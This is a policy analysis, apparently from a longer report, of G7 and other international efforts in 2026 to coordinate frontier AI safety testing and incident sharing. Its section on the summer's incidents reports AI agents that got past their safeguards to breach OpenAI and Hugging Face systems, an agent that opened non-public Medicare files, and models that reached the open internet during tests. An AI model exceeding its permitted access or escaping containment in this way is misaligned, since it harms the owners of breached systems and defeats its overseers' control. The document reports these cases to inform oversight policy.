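A tabletop exercise is a good way to find coordination problems. An official may discover that a contact has left, that two authorities each expect the other to call the software supplier, or that a privacy rule prevents them from sharing a bank's name. These problems are easy to fix beforehand, and doing so could save hours during an attack.

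The earlier example of a flaw in a Canadian payment program would make a useful scenario, because participants would soon notice that there is no rule on giving banks advance notice. They would need the cybersecurity agencies and the supplier to settle the matter properly, but the reports from Bangkok mention neither agencies nor software suppliers as participants. The EU's transport exercise this year was broader. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports that participants had to share information at technical, operational and political levels.

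Officials cannot learn from a crisis exercise how capable a new model is. Planners have to choose how quickly the invented attack develops, which can determine whether the authorities seem prepared. Suppose the authorities need 36 hours to agree on a common warning to banks. If the scenario gives attackers five days to build a working attack, the authorities finish with 84 hours to spare. If a real model lets attackers build it in one day, the warning comes 12 hours too late. Officials who had rehearsed only the five-day scenario might be overconfident.

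Planners can reduce this problem by running the same scenario at several speeds. In this example, they would find that the authorities' procedure fails whenever attackers need less than 36 hours. They could then ask an AI testing institute whether current models are faster than that. That would be much easier to answer than how dangerous frontier AI is in general, and if the answer was yes, officials would know which procedure to change.

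A technical exercise can provide some evidence that a tabletop exercise cannot. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, in which a team of hackers attacked simulated national systems for seven days. About 1,800 people took part, including energy company staff and lawyers. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, which observers could see on a map. AI played only a minor part in the exercise. Japan's idea of using advanced models in drills could give AI a larger role if a model attacked a safe copy of a bank's systems while staff defended it. But the bank would first need permission to use a suitable model.

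The US government may soon have better information for such scenarios than its partners. The White House's new AI task force held its first meeting on 15 October. According to the South Korean outlet Newspim, the task force plans procedures for AI laboratories to warn the government early about security breaches, hacking and ways around models' safeguards. Newspim mentions no arrangement for passing these warnings to allies.

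The US Treasury co-chairs the Cyber Expert Group, so it is well placed to share some of what it learns. In its account of the May exercise, it said it looked forward to deepening practical cooperation through the group (US Treasury, 2026). It could start by telling the planners how long a current model needs to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. The planners could then set a realistic pace for the exercise without learning the details of any unpatched flaw.

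## France's proposal for a G7 group on frontier AI, autumn 2026

G7 finance ministers reportedly approved joint exercises on frontier AI on 15 October 2026. Five days later, G7 digital ministers met online but could not agree on a joint text about AI security. France wanted a high-level group that would test the most advanced models and share information on risks and incidents, but the United States declined to commit to one.

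### What France asked for

Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, described the plan to the French Senate on 4 November. Politico reported her remarks, and topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) relays that report in Greek. Le Hénanff said she had sought a commitment from the other G7 members at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. The group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and shared information among its members about possible risks and incidents.

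Both tasks went further than the ministers' agreement in May. *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes that agreement as further discussions on "a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks". Officials can compare frameworks by reading documents that developers have already published, but they need access to a model to test it and need someone to report an incident before they can discuss it. France was therefore asking for evaluation access and prompt disclosure, which for the best-known models depend on American companies.

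President Macron said in June that work on a platform for cooperation among democracies would finish in September. There is little public record of the September talks. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and that conversation may be the first of Le Hénanff's two meetings. A Jiji Press report, *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, describes the October meeting as the ministers' first gathering since May, so the September talks were probably an informal call.

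### The summer's incidents

The request to share information on incidents followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had detected a breach of its systems by an autonomous agent. OpenAI later announced that its models were responsible. During an internal cybersecurity test, they had got past their safeguards and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

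A second incident shows the risk of relying on the developer to report a breach. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Before then, unless Australian staff had noticed the intrusion themselves, they could not look for the weakness the agent had used or check whether anyone else had used it.

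A G7 group would have helped only partly. If a developer took 30 days to report an incident to its home government, and that government took another five to warn its allies, the allies would hear on day 35. A group that cut the second step to one day would bring this forward to day 31. Requiring developers to report within three days would bring it forward to day 8, even without a group. The first step causes most of the delay, and a government can shorten it only by law or by agreement with the company. Australia is also outside the G7, so it would have depended on a member to pass the warning on.

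The group would have been more useful for noticing patterns. An official who knew only about the Medicare files might have seen the incident as one company's isolated mistake. An official who also knew about the Hugging Face incident, and about the Anthropic models that had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, would have had reason to ask every developer how it contains its agents.

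### The chair's statement of 20 October

After the October meeting, the French presidency issued a chair's statement, which does not commit the other members. Le Hénanff later told senators that the United States was unwilling to issue a joint statement with the other six countries.

The Japanese editor 春夏冬, working from the Japanese government's provisional translation, writes that the text describes two kinds of danger from frontier models. The models may have security weaknesses or behave in ways nobody intended, which could lead to a loss of control. Malicious actors may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release.

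The statement is firmest on information, calling for a coordinated approach among G7 members to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. But it does not appear to define an incident or set a time limit for reporting one. Without a clear definition, one government might report only successful break-ins while another also reported failed attempts, making their figures hard to compare.

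The statement lists the high-level group only as one of several options ministers could consider. It also gives the group a narrower task than the one Le Hénanff described to the Senate. The group would help the G7 tracks coordinate, especially when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them at once. It would not do testing; the statement instead suggests using the work of national bodies, the international network of AI institutes, standards organisations and the OECD, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts.

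France may have chosen the weaker version to win American support. A chair's statement is also supposed to reflect the discussion, so the presidency could not just write in its full plan and attribute it to the meeting.

Even the narrower group would have filled a gap. The statement lists four existing channels: the digital ministers' working group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the Cyber Expert Group and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track. In the earlier example of a flaw in a Canadian payment program, no G7 body had the job of deciding whether to tell banks about the patch before hospitals. A group with senior people from all four channels could have decided this in one call, if their governments had given them the authority.

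Jiji Press reported that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation", which is firmer wording than a chair's statement supports. According to the agency, ministers discussed rapid reporting of and responses to cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks. They had already promised in May to discuss how to compare risk assessments, so they made little visible progress on that point in almost five months.

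The statement also refers to the Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary reporting form. By May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, and by 2 October the answers of 31 were public, 12 more than in the first round. The number of Japanese companies stayed at seven. Nobody tests the models to check these answers. Japan launched the process, so it had good reason to prefer existing schemes to a new body. Its minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with other G7 members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing.

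### Why the United States refused

Le Hénanff told the Senate that Washington had chosen its own approach and asked the others to wait for the results of its assessment. An anonymous White House official gave Politico a different reason, saying the French proposal was vaguely defined and risked creating unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety*. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

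France could bring back the same plan later if Washington only wanted to finish its own assessment first, but would have to rewrite it if Washington objected to the body itself. Le Hénanff proposed resuming talks in December, but none appear to have been reported by early that month.

The complaint that the proposal is vague has some basis. France has not published who would belong to the group, which laboratories would do the testing, what developers would have to hand over or who could read the results. The chair's statement describes a group without a testing role, which adds to the confusion. However, governments usually settle such details in negotiation, and neither account mentions an American counterproposal.

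The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker. If seven governments each negotiated separately to test the models of five developers, they would need 35 agreements, and each developer would have to answer seven sets of questions. A joint group could manage with five agreements. It would add meetings for officials but probably save work for the companies, which the White House says it wants to help.

A more likely obstacle is that the United States had less to gain than the others. In June, Anthropic had promised US agencies, but not other G7 governments, early access to its most capable models. A group that shared test results evenly would have reduced this advantage. The other members could offer something in return, such as the work of the UK's AI Security Institute and reports of attacks on their own networks, but it is not known whether France made such an offer.

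Politics mattered too. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the views of other leaders, including China's Xi Jinping. A joint statement calling for coordinated action on risk would have been awkward for an administration that had just taken that position.

The finance ministers' exercises were easier for Washington to accept. The US Treasury already co-chairs the Cyber Expert Group, and officials can rehearse a crisis without asking any company for its model. France might therefore do better to propose sharing incident reports through existing groups first and leave testing until later.

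### Canada's technology stability board

Canada wanted a more permanent organisation. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, said in September that it would make sense to create a similar board for AI safety. Solomon then discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to the Canadian Press story *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, published by Narcity.

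The Financial Stability Board is an attractive model because its members agreed to coordinate without giving up legal authority to an international body, but several of its other features would be hard to copy.

| Feature | In finance | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling knowledge | Members compare risks they see at home | Could work in much the same way |
| Legal powers of members | Supervisors can inspect banks, demand records and restrict their business | Most AI institutes test only what developers share; the European Commission has some powers under the AI Act |
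| Location of firms | Every member has banks to supervise | A few countries, above all the United States, have most of the leading developers |
| Common measures | Capital and liquidity ratios, among others | No agreed measure of how dangerous a model is |
| Pace | Members may take years to adopt a standard | Developers release new models every few months |

The difference in legal powers matters most. FSB standards have an effect because national supervisors can enforce them. The director of an AI institute might support an equally good standard but have no right to enter a developer's offices or delay a release. For an AI board to work in the same way, its members would first need national laws giving them these powers.

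Even then, the location of developers would weaken peer pressure. Suppose 24 countries agree that public testers should receive every frontier model 14 days before release. Developers release ten such models in a year, eight of them American, one Chinese and one French. If every country except the United States and China applies the rule, 92 per cent of members comply, but the testers receive only one of the ten models. A country that applies a banking standard at least makes its own banks safer, whereas a country with no frontier developer could adopt this rule and gain nothing from it.

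Solomon's version of the board would also evaluate individual models, whereas the FSB leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. It would need specialist staff, secure computers and access to unreleased systems, so it would resemble an international testing laboratory more than the FSB. A board closer to the FSB would leave testing to national institutes, help them agree on methods and publish which developers had cooperated. This would be less ambitious, but it could begin without a new law or American participation.

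Membership is also unclear. The Canadian Press reported that Solomon convened G20 ministers on 18 September, while a later UK–Canada text describes the participants as "like-minded ministers". The FSB includes China, which has important AI developers. Including China would let a board cover more models but make the United States and its companies more reluctant to hand over unreleased ones.

On 3 December, Solomon said that a global safety board had become more urgent, but he did not confirm that anyone would set one up. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he spoke days after the disclosure of an apparent attack on Canadian government systems. It affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system, and the government described the attack as AI-enabled. Solomon also announced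 C$2 million for cybersecurity research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The money may help Canada understand such attacks, but an international testing body would need far more.

### Cooperation in smaller groups

Some of what France wanted could still develop elsewhere. In October, the UK and Canada renewed an AI security partnership they first announced in May 2024. They plan to work on compatible security standards, exchange information and regularly discuss what frontier models can do and how to test them. Sensitive reports may go through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, according to the text carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

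This arrangement between the UK and Canada covers much of the French plan for two of the G7 countries. The UK has experience testing frontier models, and Canada has a strong research community. Their firmest commitment is to exchange knowledge. They promise only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They would still need developers' permission to test a model, and the UK may not be free to share with Canada everything it learns under its agreements with developers.

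Covering the whole group would also take many bilateral agreements. The seven G7 countries and the EU form 28 pairs, and the British–Canadian partnership covers one of them. Sharing through the Five Eyes would add the United States, Australia and New Zealand but leave out France, Germany, Italy and Japan. In a case like the Medicare incident, Australia could have warned Britain and Canada through the Five Eyes, but France and Japan might not have been told.

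Le Hénanff said France would continue with its European partners, using the expertise of INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, its public research institute for digital science. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has spoken of working with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand information from developers, which the proposed G7 group could not have done.

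European leaders held their first summit discussion of AI in Dublin in November, four years after the release of ChatGPT. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned them that people could lose control of AI, and they also heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral. There was still little agreement on whether Europe should focus on building its own frontier models or on regulation, according to a Politico report relayed in Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*. Latvia's prime minister said on arrival that there were much more important things to discuss. The Commission can use its existing powers without the leaders' agreement, but it would need their support for new money or a new institution.

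The separate American approach has the clearest timetable. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. At a meeting on 3 December, they set a year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors and creating in-house teams to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which was the problem at Hugging Face.

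An auditor inside a company may see more than a foreign testing institute, including logs of what agents did during failed experiments. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The White House announced no arrangement for sharing audit results with allies. The companies have until 31 December just to hire the auditors, so if the assessment that Le Hénanff was told to wait for depends on these audits, France will probably not see it during its G7 presidency.

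### The presidencies of 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in January 2027. It will then set the agenda for digital ministers and can issue its own chair's statements. It could drop the idea of a high-level group by not scheduling a discussion. In May, Le Hénanff said France had persuaded the United States to recognise the need to discuss AI security, which Washington had not accepted at the start of the talks, as AFP reported in Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique*.

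An American presidency could also win support that France could not. If the United States proposed a group of its own design, US companies would probably cooperate, and the other members would find it hard to refuse better information. It could offer them, for instance, summaries of the company audits or early warning of incidents like the Medicare one. However, the United States would decide what to share and could stop sharing it.

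The UK takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for an international "pact" on AI. He has set out four principles: human control of AI, transparency about what laboratories discover, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and making the most of the technology's benefits. Independent verification comes closest to the testing France wanted. British officials expect to begin with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

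One person familiar with the British discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing, in which countries could choose to join and no single government could block the rest. This would avoid the problem France met in October. But if the United States stayed out, the pact would not cover most frontier developers unless they joined voluntarily or had to comply to sell in countries that had signed.

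The UK is well placed to involve finance ministries because Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England chairs the FSB. The G20 created the FSB, so it would also be a natural place for Canada's proposal, although Burnham has not publicly adopted the proposal. A modest first step would be to ask the auditors hired under the American accord to use methods that other governments recognise. This would not require Washington to join a new body, and the companies have already accepted auditors.

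Burnham told members of Parliament that November 2027, when G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester, would be too late to agree on safeguards. Jonathan Black, who negotiated for earlier British prime ministers at the G20, expects officials to use their first meeting, in December or January, and another in March to settle the outline of what the leaders will try to agree.
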